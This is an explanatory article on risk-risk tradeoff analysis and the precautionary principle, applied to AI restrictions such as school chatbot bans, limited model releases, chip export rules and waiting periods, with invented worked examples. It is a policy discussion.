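# Risk-risk tradeoff analysis and the countervailing harms of restricting AI

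## What restricting AI means, and what a risk tradeoff is

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis judges a protective measure by its effect on every risk it changes, not only the one it is meant to reduce. Lowering one risk often raises another, so the analysis is used to determine whether the measure lowers the total. John Graham, a policy analyst, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, laid out the method in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, mostly with health and environmental regulation in mind. It also applies to limits on artificial intelligence (AI), which can cause harm as well as prevent it. Governments, school districts and the companies that build AI systems adopted or proposed many such limits in 2026.

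Aspirin is an everyday example of a risk tradeoff. It eases a headache, but it can upset the stomach and occasionally causes Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that mostly affects children. Whether to take it depends on these risks as well as the headache, so it is worth taking for most adults with a bad headache but may not be for someone with a stomach ulcer. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) used this example to argue that government rules also cause "iatrogenic" injuries, the medical term for injuries caused by medical care itself.

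Wiener thought it almost certain that the previous three decades of risk regulation had, overall, done more good than harm, and he rejected the idea that this is a case against regulation. He also warned that some alleged tradeoffs, possibly including some on his own list, were exaggerated, and that each one needs evidence.

### The basic terms

A *restriction* is any rule or choice that slows, limits or stops the development, release or use of AI. It can be a law, a school district's policy, or a company's decision not to release a product.

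Suppose a company trains an AI model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and decides not to release it. The *target risk* is the risk that a measure aims to reduce, in this case that criminals use the model for attacks. A *countervailing risk* is one that the measure creates or increases. Here, the people who defend a hospital's network can't use the model either, so flaws they would have found and repaired remain.

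A restriction can also have good side effects. A *co-benefit* is an unintended reduction in some risk other than the one the measure targets. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March 2026 draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. If the halt also meant less pollution from the power plants that would have supplied those centres, the cleaner air would be a co-benefit. (A supporter who wanted cleaner air all along would count it as part of the target, but the total would be the same.) An analysis that lists only the harmful side effects is biased against the restriction. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, insisted that a full analysis count both kinds, and pointed to the Covid-19 shutdowns, which brought isolation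 and hunger but could also reduce air pollution.

A *forgone benefit* is a good that the restricted activity would have produced, such as a life saved. Wiener's older example is a ban on asbestos, which prevents cancers but may also take away the best lining for car brakes and so cause deaths on the road. An AI example might be a medicine that reaches patients two years late because researchers couldn't use a model to find it sooner.

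When a government bans one pesticide, farmers may switch to a worse one. This is a *substitute risk*, a danger that appears or grows because something else replaces the restricted activity. Similarly, a city that keeps self-driving cars off its streets keeps human drivers on them, along with the crashes that tired and drunk drivers cause. If self-driving cars are safer, an analysis could mistakenly count the same road deaths twice, once as lives the cars would have saved and once as deaths in crashes caused by the humans who drove instead.

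*Displacement* occurs when a restricted activity continues elsewhere, at a later date or among different people. For example, a pupil whose school blocks chatbots can use one on a phone at home. Displacement differs from substitution, in which something else replaces the restricted activity. Displacement cancels part of the reduction in the target risk, and it can make matters worse if the people who take up the activity are less careful than those who stopped.

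Costs differ from countervailing risks, though people often confuse the two. Wiener asked readers to imagine treatment that was free and available to every patient. It would still injure some of them. Similarly, an American chip maker's lost sales under an export rule are a cost of the rule, while any new danger the rule creates is a countervailing risk. Some economists convert costs into deaths, reasoning that poorer people tend to live shorter lives. Wiener kept that calculation separate because a cheap rule can have more dangerous side effects than a very expensive one.

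All of these quantities are differences between what happens with the measure and what would have happened without it. Wiener pointed out that, for workers who remove asbestos from buildings, the countervailing risk is only the amount by which their job is more dangerous than the work they would otherwise have been doing. Likewise, a pupil's loss under a school ban is the difference between what she would have learned from an AI tutor and what she learns from whatever fills that time, which may be a good teacher.

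### Five forms of restriction

The most familiar restrictions are limits on use. New York City has barred pupils through 8th grade (about age 14) from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city wants children to work through hard problems themselves, with teachers and classmates. It exempted some pupils, including those with disabilities who rely on assistive technology and those still learning English, whom a blanket ban would probably have harmed most. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

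According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils within hours, but it covers only school devices, so pupils can still use AI on their phones at home. Axios cited some studies that link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, which is the target risk, and others that find AI tutors improve learning, which is the forgone benefit. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) questions whether a district can technically carry out such a ban when software makers are building AI into so many of the tools pupils already use.

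Restrictions can also apply earlier, to a model's release. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. As Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the same skill that makes such a model dangerous in the wrong hands makes it useful for repairing software. Withholding it from everyone would have lowered the target risk but raised the countervailing risk. So the company gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

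Anthropic also expected that other developers, some less committed to safety, would soon have similar models. On that view, limiting release mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws, and its value depends on how many they fix before then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) later introduced a finer restriction by offering one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available by application to organisations doing beneficial work in those fields. The side effects fall on people such as security researchers with legitimate purposes whose requests Fable's safeguards block and who have not yet completed the application for Mythos.

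A government can also restrict the inputs to AI models instead of the models themselves. Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States has controlled their export to China for some years. Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close that route ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as set out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

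The rule is a response to displacement, and it shows how such responses can extend to more countries. The Bureau also imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be sent on elsewhere, but it exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian firm with no connection to China may now have to wait for a licence because of what others might do with the same chips.

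Required tests and waits let the work go ahead, but only after a check or an interval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and his company would be subject to it. His outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reported that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new model and using it for the company's own AI research, and that Anthropic has committed itself to a 14-day version. A wait has an end date, so it delays benefits rather than preventing them. Its value depends on what people do with the interval and on whether developers outside the law's reach wait too.

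Other restrictions ban building certain AI systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from the same office, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A permanent ban gives up any benefits such systems would have brought for as long as it holds. It also gives developers a stronger reason to move abroad than a short wait does. The sponsors respond that the United States should seek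 international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

These five forms have such different side effects that no single verdict on "restricting AI" can be right. Proof that New York's moratorium makes children lose a term of mathematics, for example, would prove nothing about chip licences. Nor are people simply for or against restriction. In the same essay, Amodei supports required tests, a wait and export controls, but calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

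### When one outcome is irreversible

New York's moratorium runs for one year, and a panel that includes pupils, parents and teachers will assess its effects and make recommendations for the years after. If children have fallen behind, the city can change course. Wiener favours rules like this where new knowledge is likely to arrive, so that regulators can correct their mistakes, but he makes an exception for the worst dangers. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can learn from one and do better next time, so Wiener thinks such risks make the strongest case for precautions in advance.

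The strength of a case for restricting AI depends on how one weighs a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The usual tool is *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that delaying an AI system would certainly cause 1,000 deaths, because a medicine arrives late, but would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the lower chance of extinction would save an expected 8,000 lives, so the delay would have a net gain of 7,000. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by only one in ten million, it would save an expected 800 lives, for a net loss of 200. These figures are made up, but nobody can measure the effect of a delay on the chance of extinction to within a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the answer here.

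The result also depends on whose interests we count. The *person-affecting view* counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The figures above roughly follow this view, since they include only people already alive. The *impersonal view* also counts possible future people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. If we add a trillion such people to the second case, a risk reduction of one in ten million is worth another 100,000 expected lives. The delay, which narrowly failed the earlier comparison, now passes by a wide margin, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the restriction because they disagree about who counts.

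Amodei thinks that restricting AI, like developing it too fast, could lead to an irreversible outcome, so a restriction doesn't always add safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that building too fast is reckless, but that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it in the hands of authoritarian powers. If such a power used AI to make its rule permanent, that too could be a drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Wiener calls such choices "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs" and holds that precautions against the worst risks must face the same scrutiny as any others. The questions for any restriction on AI are then whether it lowers total risk, counting all its effects, and whether anyone can judge that when one of the possible outcomes is irreversible.

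## Graham and Wiener's method for lowering total risk

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, argued through a set of case studies that American health and environmental policy too often created new risks while reducing old ones. Their remedy has three steps, which Wiener later called confront, compare and innovate. The analyst works out everything a measure would change, weighs the risks that would fall against those that would rise, and then looks for a different design that would lower both. The best design may leave slightly more of the target risk in place than the original measure would.

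Suppose a government bans chatbots from giving medical advice because some people die from following wrong answers. (The case and its figures are invented.) Those deaths are the target risk. The ban's side effects depend on what people do instead of asking a chatbot.

### Confronting the full set of effects

Someone with chest pain at midnight might search the web, ring a nurse, go to an emergency department or wait until morning. Each choice carries some risk, sometimes to other patients. Graham and Wiener classified countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the target harm and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, sets out the four resulting types. Here they are for the chatbot ban, where the target harm is injury to users from wrong medical advice.

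| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: former chatbot users follow wrong advice from a website | Risk substitution: former chatbot users go to a crowded emergency department and catch an infection there |
| Different people | Risk transfer: so many people ring a nurse helpline that hurried nurses give wrong advice to callers who never used a chatbot | Risk transformation: the emergency department is so full that a crash victim waits too long and bleeds to death |

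A substitute risk is different from what the book calls "risk substitution." For example, the bad website in the table is also a substitute risk, but Graham and Wiener would call its effect an offset.

One rule can produce several types of risk tradeoff at once. Graham's chapter on fuel-economy standards for cars, as Esty summarises it, found that efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards also made new cars more expensive, which gave people a reason to keep their older, less efficient ones. Both effects offset part of the fuel saving. Manufacturers also responded to the standards by building smaller cars, which created a different kind of harm by exposing people to more injury and death in crashes.

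The type of risk affects how hard the next step will be. An analyst can subtract an offset directly from the reduction in the target risk, since the harm and the victims are the same. A substitution requires some way to weigh different harms, such as an infection against a wrong dose. With a transfer, the harms match, but one group becomes safer while another faces more risk. A transformation raises both problems.

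Regulators often miss side effects outside their own field, and Wiener compared them to hospital departments. A Harvard study of more than 30,000 patient records from New York State found that 72 per cent of injuries from medical care did not come from a physician's error, and traced 58 per cent to gaps in hospitals' administrative procedures. For example, a specialist might prescribe a drug without knowing that the patient was allergic to it, even though another department knew. Government agencies divide up their work similarly. A rule against air pollution can lead factories to put their waste into water or landfill instead, which a different office is responsible for.

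Wiener attributed this to specialisation rather than malice or incompetence. Specialists know more about their own subject, and looking beyond it takes time and money. Their legal mandates are also often narrow, because the legislative committees that write them are specialised too. In the chatbot case, an agency responsible for preventing chatbot errors would have little reason to measure queues in emergency departments.

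Politics adds to the problem. Graham and Wiener used the term "omitted voice" for people who bear a side effect but take no part in the decision, often because the harm is spread thinly over a large group. Mental shortcuts also contribute. Esty's example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which aroused far more passion than burning coal, despite coal's well-documented harm to the air. The same difficulty arises with AI. If a man dies after following a chatbot's advice, his family may have the conversation on his phone, but nobody may ever connect a death in a queue with the chatbot ban that made the queue longer.

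The book's main advice to policymakers was to "treat the whole patient". Esty found this too abstract to be very useful, and thought Graham and Wiener had avoided the obvious conclusion of their own analysis, which was to centralise. He preferred Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts in the White House with authority across agencies. By 1998 Wiener was calling for a "primary risk manager" for the whole government, modelled on a family doctor who sends patients to specialists and keeps track of what they all prescribe.

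### Comparing unlike risks

Graham and Wiener named seven factors for comparing risks, which Wiener lists as probability, severity, population, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and fairness of distribution.

The basic calculation combines the probability of a harm, its severity and the size of the population exposed. A one-in-a-million chance of death for each of 50 million people comes to 50 expected deaths. So does a one-in-a-thousand chance for each of 50,000 people, though everyone in the smaller group faces a risk a thousand times greater. Sometimes this calculation is enough to decide between two risks. In the book's chapter on eating fish, the added cancer risk from toxic substances in the fish was tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease from a lower-fat diet. In the chapter on drinking water, using less chlorine would mean fewer cancers, but the added disease from germs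 in the water would probably far outweigh that gain.

Uncertainty is harder to handle, because caution about one risk can lead regulators to neglect another. Regulators often assume the worst about a target risk, for example by relying on results from the most sensitive species of laboratory animal. Wiener pointed out that an agency that exaggerates the target risk and ignores the side effects may choose a stricter rule that leaves people less safe overall. He wanted analysts to treat the evidence on both sides evenhandedly. For the chatbot ban, that would rule out counting every suspected death from wrong advice while demanding firm proof of every death of someone waiting in a queue.

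The type of impact matters because people don't regard all deaths as equal. In research that Wiener cites, people who faced equal chances of dying from a sudden injury or from cancer preferred the injury by a factor of about two. A simple count of deaths leaves out this preference, as well as when the deaths occur and how many years of life are lost. Germs in drinking water can kill within weeks, while a cancer may take decades to appear. A death at 85 usually takes away fewer years of life than a death at 25, so Wiener cautioned against simply comparing deaths from hospital care, whose victims are often old and already very ill, with deaths in car crashes.

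An unfair distribution of risk can count against a measure that saves lives overall. Passenger-side airbags in American cars killed some children but saved a larger number of adults. Wiener observed that the children had no choice and no political voice, whereas many of the adults had chosen not to wear a seat belt. The method includes fairness among the factors to consider but gives no formula for weighing it, so two careful analysts who agree on the numbers can still reach different answers.

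Wiener argued that governments have to choose between such different things, even though critics may conclude that they can't be compared: "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily." He also thought that no one could call a risk acceptable or unacceptable on its own. Patients accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumour, but may refuse a headache pill that makes them slightly sick. He did not insist on numbers, and thought that how elaborate the comparison should be depends on the stakes and urgency of the decision.

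### Looking for a risk-superior option

With fixed technology and resources, more protection against one risk often means less protection against another. Graham and Wiener drew this tradeoff as a curve, the *risk protection frontier*, which they adapted from the curve economists use to show the combinations of goods an economy can produce. The vertical axis shows protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis shows protection against the countervailing risk. The curve slopes downwards, and each point shows the most protection against one risk that society can get for a given amount of protection against the other.

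Wiener used airbags to explain the method. According to US government figures published in 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives since their introduction in the 1980s and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each death.

Point A on the curve represents the original airbags, which protect adults well in a crash but protect children poorly from the airbag itself. A weaker airbag would be point B, further down the curve, where fewer children die but the airbag also saves fewer adults. If every life counts equally, moving from A to B is worthwhile only if it saves more children than the number of additional adults who die. The totals for A aren't enough to determine this, because they don't show what would have happened in the same crashes with a weaker airbag.

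Point C lies on a higher curve. It represents a "smart" airbag that saves more adults and kills fewer children, which is what Graham and Wiener meant by a risk-superior option. Wiener later described such an airbag as one that adjusts to whoever is in the seat. He also mentioned a simpler remedy, requiring children to ride in the back. Both kinds of original airbag saved many more people than they killed, so a regulator who asked only whether they did more good than harm would have had no reason to look for either improvement.

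Medicine has a long record of such improvements. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister began using antiseptics, and in one hospital the death rate from infection after amputations fell from 45 to 15 per cent. But the antiseptics also damaged patients' tissue. Lister spent two decades trying to make them gentler, and surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments with heat before operating. Wiener concluded that a better option makes better tradeoffs possible but does not eliminate them, and that it costs money to develop. Until one exists, a regulator has to choose between A and B.

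Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model can be seen as a search for point C. Whether the release was risk-superior depends on how well the organisations with access kept the model from people who would misuse it.

### The chatbot ban in numbers

Suppose the ban prevents 80 deaths a year among people who would have followed a chatbot's wrong advice. It causes 50 deaths a year through the websites, infections, hurried nurses and queues in the table above. It also prevents another 10 deaths a year because some people who go to a doctor instead turn out to have a second illness, which the doctor treats in time. The net gain is 80 + 10 − 50 = 40 lives a year.

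Engineers then propose a redesign. The chatbot still answers medical questions, but it must first ask about warning signs and tell anyone who reports one to see a doctor or call an ambulance. This averts 70 deaths and causes 5, among people who stay at home because the chatbot wrongly reassured them. There is no co-benefit. The net gain is 65 lives, 25 more than under the ban.

Wiener discussed several rules for making such a choice, and they give different answers here. The medical maxim "first, do no harm" would forbid both measures, since each causes some deaths, so none of the deaths from wrong advice would be prevented. A regulator who ignored side effects would pick the ban, because 80 is more than 70. The political scientist Charles Lindblom recommended something close to this in 1959, arguing that every important interest has some agency to watch over it. Wiener thought this far too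 hopeful because so many people have no such agency. A third rule, that a measure must do more good than harm, allows both options and gives no basis for choosing between them.

Wiener's own rule was to choose the option with the largest difference between the fall in the target risk and the rise in countervailing risk. With co-benefits added, the quantity to maximise is:

net reduction = fall in target risk + co-benefits − rise in countervailing risk

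This favours the redesign and shows why a side effect matters even when it is smaller than the main benefit. The ban is still better than doing nothing, but the 50 deaths it causes make it worse than the redesign. In a fuller version, Wiener also subtracted the measure's other costs to society, so an extremely expensive redesign might no longer be the best option.

Strictly speaking, the redesign is not risk-superior to the ban. Wiener reserved that term for an option that does at least as well against the target risk and has milder side effects, but the redesign would result in ten more deaths a year from wrong advice. If better screening raised the number of these deaths that the redesign prevents from 70 to 80, it would qualify. Without that improvement, the case for the redesign depends on accepting those ten deaths, and losing the ten lives that the ban saves by accident, in exchange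 for 45 fewer deaths from side effects.

### When to stop tracing side effects

Side effects have side effects of their own, and nobody can trace them all. Longer queues might lead a hospital to hire more nurses, perhaps from care homes, which would then be short of staff. Wiener proposed minimizing the sum of *deliberation cost*, what it takes to study a side effect, and *error cost*, the harm done by overlooking it. An agency should continue its analysis until the deliberation cost of the next step would exceed the error cost that step could be expected to prevent.

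Suppose the government could adopt the chatbot ban today or first spend three months searching for something better. The ban saves a net 40 lives a year, so a three-month delay would lose 10 lives. If the search has an even chance of finding the redesign, which saves 25 more lives a year than the ban, its expected gain is 12.5 lives a year, which would make up for the delay within the first year of the new rule. With a one-in-ten chance of success, it would take four years.

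The calculation changes if the ban is already in force while officials study it, because three months of study then prolong any harm the ban is doing. Wiener noted that this happens under laws that keep a product off the market until the analysis is complete, as American law does with new drugs. A rule that AI companies must wait for a full assessment before releasing a model would work the same way, and a more thorough assessment would delay the release longer.

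Wiener admitted that the stopping rule is circular. To know whether a side effect is worth studying, an analyst must already have some idea of its size, and getting that idea takes study. Stopping after the second or third link in the causal chain isn't safe either, because distant effects are not necessarily smaller than near ones. The analyst could first estimate the likely value of more information, but would then have to decide how much effort to put into that estimate, and so on without end.

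Wiener concluded that the problem has no exact mathematical solution and looked for practical ones. One was for agencies to screen quickly for possible side effects, then check in some cases whether a full analysis confirms their first impressions. Another was for governments to give these decisions to institutions that can analyse side effects cheaply, though he found it hard to name any. In 2020 he still recommended weighing the value of more information against the expense and delay of gathering it, citing a chapter he wrote that year with Graham and Lisa Robinson.

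### Does the method count only the harms?

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz (2002) argued that the method is seriously biased. Its users look for the harmful side effects of regulation and overlook the beneficial ones, called co-benefits, so their conclusions consistently tilt against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz wanted to keep the method but add an equally serious search for co-benefits.

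Leaving out a co-benefit can reverse the verdict on a policy. The chatbot ban would save a net 40 lives, or 30 if its co-benefit were left out, which is still a net benefit. But if the ban caused 85 deaths instead of 50, it would save a net 5 lives, and leaving out the co-benefit would turn that into a net loss of 5.

Much of Rascoff and Revesz's evidence comes from what the method's leading advocates wrote. The economist Kip Viscusi and the law professor Cass Sunstein both urged agencies to consider the wider effects of their rules, but discussed only the harmful ones. Several bills in Congress would have required agencies to report the "substitution risks" of new rules, and were silent on co-benefits. A dispute over ground-level ozone, a pollutant that damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, went the same way. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection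 Agency to consider whether cleaner air would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. Judge Stephen Williams thought it "bizarre" to look at only half of a substance's effects on health. He did not mention any duty to look for co-benefits. (The agency later judged the extra harm negligible beside the gains from cleaner air.)

Rascoff and Revesz traced the bias to the method's rise during two drives to reduce regulation, one under President Reagan and the other after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections. They thought the courts made the bias worse, because companies that oppose a rule gain from any delay. Those companies therefore have more reason to sue over a neglected side effect than supporters of regulation have to sue over a neglected co-benefit.

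To show that co-benefits are common, they pointed to aspirin, which doctors first used against pain and fever and now also use to prevent heart attacks. A more striking example is the limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to reduce air pollution but also made it harder to die from exhaust fumes in a closed garage. Shelef (1992), in *Unanticipated Benefits of Automotive Emission Control*, found that these unplanned benefits "far overshadow" the planned ones. In 1987 the cleaner exhaust prevented roughly 1,200 accidental deaths and 1,400 suicides, while the projected reduction in cancer was below 500 cases a year. Rascoff and Revesz's figure of 25,000 lives saved a year is about ten times too high, but even the correct figure supports their point.

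The charge is too strong as a description of the 1995 book. Rascoff and Revesz themselves quote the book's remark that there can be "coincident risk reductions", which is another term for co-benefits. Wiener replied that the book had called for a full analysis of both good and bad side effects, and that his 2020 chapter with Graham and Robinson made the point in greater detail. The method's three steps don't require an analyst to leave out co-benefits.

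But the book also claimed that co-benefits are less common than countervailing risks, and on this point the critics' argument is stronger. Graham and Wiener reasoned that organised groups press for rules that protect them and shift risks onto people with no political influence, while no similar force produces co-benefits. They also thought that officials who noticed a co-benefit would seek political support in return for it, or else remove it. Rascoff and Revesz answered that this argument covers only transfers and transformations, where the new risk falls on different people, as when recycling lead batteries exposes workers and neighbours at the smelter. Even in those cases, a group that wants a rule has good reason to prefer one with co-benefits, because the people who gain from them may become allies. And officials often can't remove a co-benefit. If a limit on sulphur dioxide leads power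 stations to burn less coal, greenhouse gas emissions also fall, whether or not anyone has offered political support in return.

Later practice also weakens the claim that governments ignore co-benefits. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) examined all the major rules that the Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. Co-benefits made up a significant share of the benefits the agency valued in money, and in nearly half of cases they were pivotal to the net-benefit calculation. This evidence covers only one agency and one law, though an important one, and it shows no general neglect of co-benefits.

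*Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation*, a podcast episode from the Regulatory Transparency Project, makes the opposite complaint, that officials can use co-benefits to justify almost anything. Its example is a rule on mercury from power stations, with projected mercury benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year against costs of $9.6 billion. The objection has some force when a cheaper measure could have delivered the same co-benefit. In that case, analysts should include the cheaper measure among the options, but they should still count all the real benefits.

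Rascoff and Revesz's charge remains valid as a warning that the side effects an analysis counts can depend on who lists them. An agency that wants to defend its rule will look hard for co-benefits, and a company that wants to defeat the rule will look hard for harms. AI companies and the campaigners who want to restrict them face the same temptation. Wiener's original formula does not help, because it subtracts countervailing risks but omits co-benefits. Anyone who applied it literally would calculate that the chatbot ban saves 30 lives a year instead of 40.

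## Sunstein's argument against strong precaution, and the replies

Regulators often have to choose before they have good evidence about either the target risk or the side effects. The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules for that situation. It began in German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread to at least fourteen international documents. Cass Sunstein objects that its strong form gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, might cause serious harm. If he is right, nobody can justify restricting AI merely by pointing out that it might be dangerous.

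### Weak and strong versions

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counted at least twenty incompatible definitions of the precautionary principle. Two texts illustrate most of the range. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This is a weak version because it only rules out one excuse for inaction. It does not require any particular action, and it lets governments consider costs.

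The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and calls for precautions even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It doesn't mention costs, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity.

Some versions go further. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) cites Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who testified to the US Senate about cloning in 2002. On his version, an activity that carries a risk of significant damage must wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur, which is a higher standard of proof than a criminal court uses.

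Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in the remedy they call for. One version might require AI developers to use the best available safeguards, while another might ban a model until its developer shows that it poses no appreciable risk. The second would stop far more work.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein accepted the weak versions of the principle. He called them a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm before any regulation. He argued against the *strong precautionary principle*, the rule that a possible serious harm calls for regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Under this rule, as he described it, the harm must still have some scientific plausibility.

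### The paralysis argument

Sunstein's argument runs as follows.

1. The strong principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Regulating is a step. It can cause serious harm by taking away benefits that would have saved lives, by giving rise to substitute risks, or by using up money that would otherwise have protected people's health.
3. For most regulations that matter, at least one of these harms is plausible enough to meet the principle's own low standard of evidence.
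4. So the strong principle forbids regulating.
5. Not regulating leaves the target risk in place, so the strong principle forbids that too.
6. A milder regulation leaves some of the target risk and causes some of the side effects, so the strong principle also forbids every compromise.

The principle therefore "condemns the very steps that it requires", as Sunstein later put it.

Genetically modified food is one of Sunstein's main examples. Some people fear that modified crops will damage ecosystems or human health, and nobody can rule this out, so the strong principle forbids the crops. But the crops might also provide cheaper and healthier food in poor countries, and banning them could then lead to many deaths, so the strong principle also forbids the ban. He took no position on which danger is greater, since his argument holds as long as both are possible. He made the same point about slow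 approval of new medicines and bans on nuclear power.

The argument does not apply to precautions that are inexpensive and have no plausible serious side effects. For these, premise 3 is false and the strong principle gives clear advice. Sunstein accepted such precautions, which he called "prudent avoidance". His objection concerns the harder cases, which are usually the ones where governments need advice.

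A defender might also reject premise 2. The Wingspread Statement refers to an "activity" and its "proponent", which suggests a factory or a pesticide, not a government rule. This reading avoids the contradiction only by ignoring any deaths the rule causes, which someone who cares about safety has no reason to do. It also doesn't fit the whole statement. Sunstein quoted two sentences, but the longer text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also requires officials to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action". Officials who did so would probably notice many of the side effects that worried Sunstein, but the text gives them no rule for choosing between two dangerous alternatives.

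### Deaths from the cost of regulation

The most disputed part of premise 2 is the claim that spending money on regulation can kill people. Sunstein (1996) reasoned in *Health-Health Tradeoffs* that an expensive rule may leave some people poorer or out of work. Poorer people have worse housing and fewer smoke detectors, suffer more stress, and tend to die younger. An expensive enough rule might therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

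Researchers have tried to estimate how much spending causes one death. Sunstein cites an estimate of $7.25 million, which the risk analyst Ralph Keeney published in 1990, and another of $15 million from 2000. He also describes a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. Dividing $200 million by the two estimates gives about 28 or 13 deaths a year from the cost. On either estimate, the rule would be well worth having if it saved 112 lives but would do more harm than good if it saved 5. If it saved 20, whether it did more good than harm would depend on which estimate was right.

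Sunstein endorsed neither number and said that nobody had unambiguously demonstrated the link. Poverty makes people ill, but illness also makes people poor, so simply comparing rich and poor people exaggerates the effect of lost income on health. Some of the studies he listed in 1996 adjust for earlier disability, but one based on National Institutes of Health data adjusts for neither earlier health nor education. The effect on deaths also depends on who loses the money. One paper he cites found that a loss of wealth had twice the effect among the poorest fifth of the population as among the richest fifth. If that is right, an AI rule that cut investors' profits would do less harm than one that raised the price of something poor households need.

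Even if the figures are right, these deaths are not a countervailing risk in Wiener's sense, because they would not occur if complying with the rule cost nothing. The remedies also differ, since a government can compensate poor households for lost income, but doing so would not make a toxic substitute safe. An analyst who has converted a rule's cost into deaths should not also subtract that cost in money.

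Sunstein's argument can rest on doubtful figures because speculative evidence is enough under the strong precautionary principle. Anyone actually weighing risks needs better evidence, and shouldn't let these estimated deaths decide a close case.

### Why the principle still seems to give advice

Governments do invoke the precautionary principle and reach definite decisions. Sunstein argued that they can do this because they apply it to some risks and overlook others. Europe, for example, was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease. He attributed this selectivity to five habits of thought.

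The first is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. People see a new technology's harms as losses and the lives it would have saved as forgone gains, which attract less attention. A belief that nature is benign makes this worse by making human intervention look like the main source of danger. Sunstein cites figures from England, where human sources caused only 25 of the 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation.

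People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. People readily think of arsenic as a poison, but it takes more thought to see that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water might make a local water supply too expensive, so that people dig private wells with more arsenic in them.

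Strong emotion can make people neglect probability. In one experiment, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, which is less than 50 per cent more money to avoid a danger 99 times as likely.

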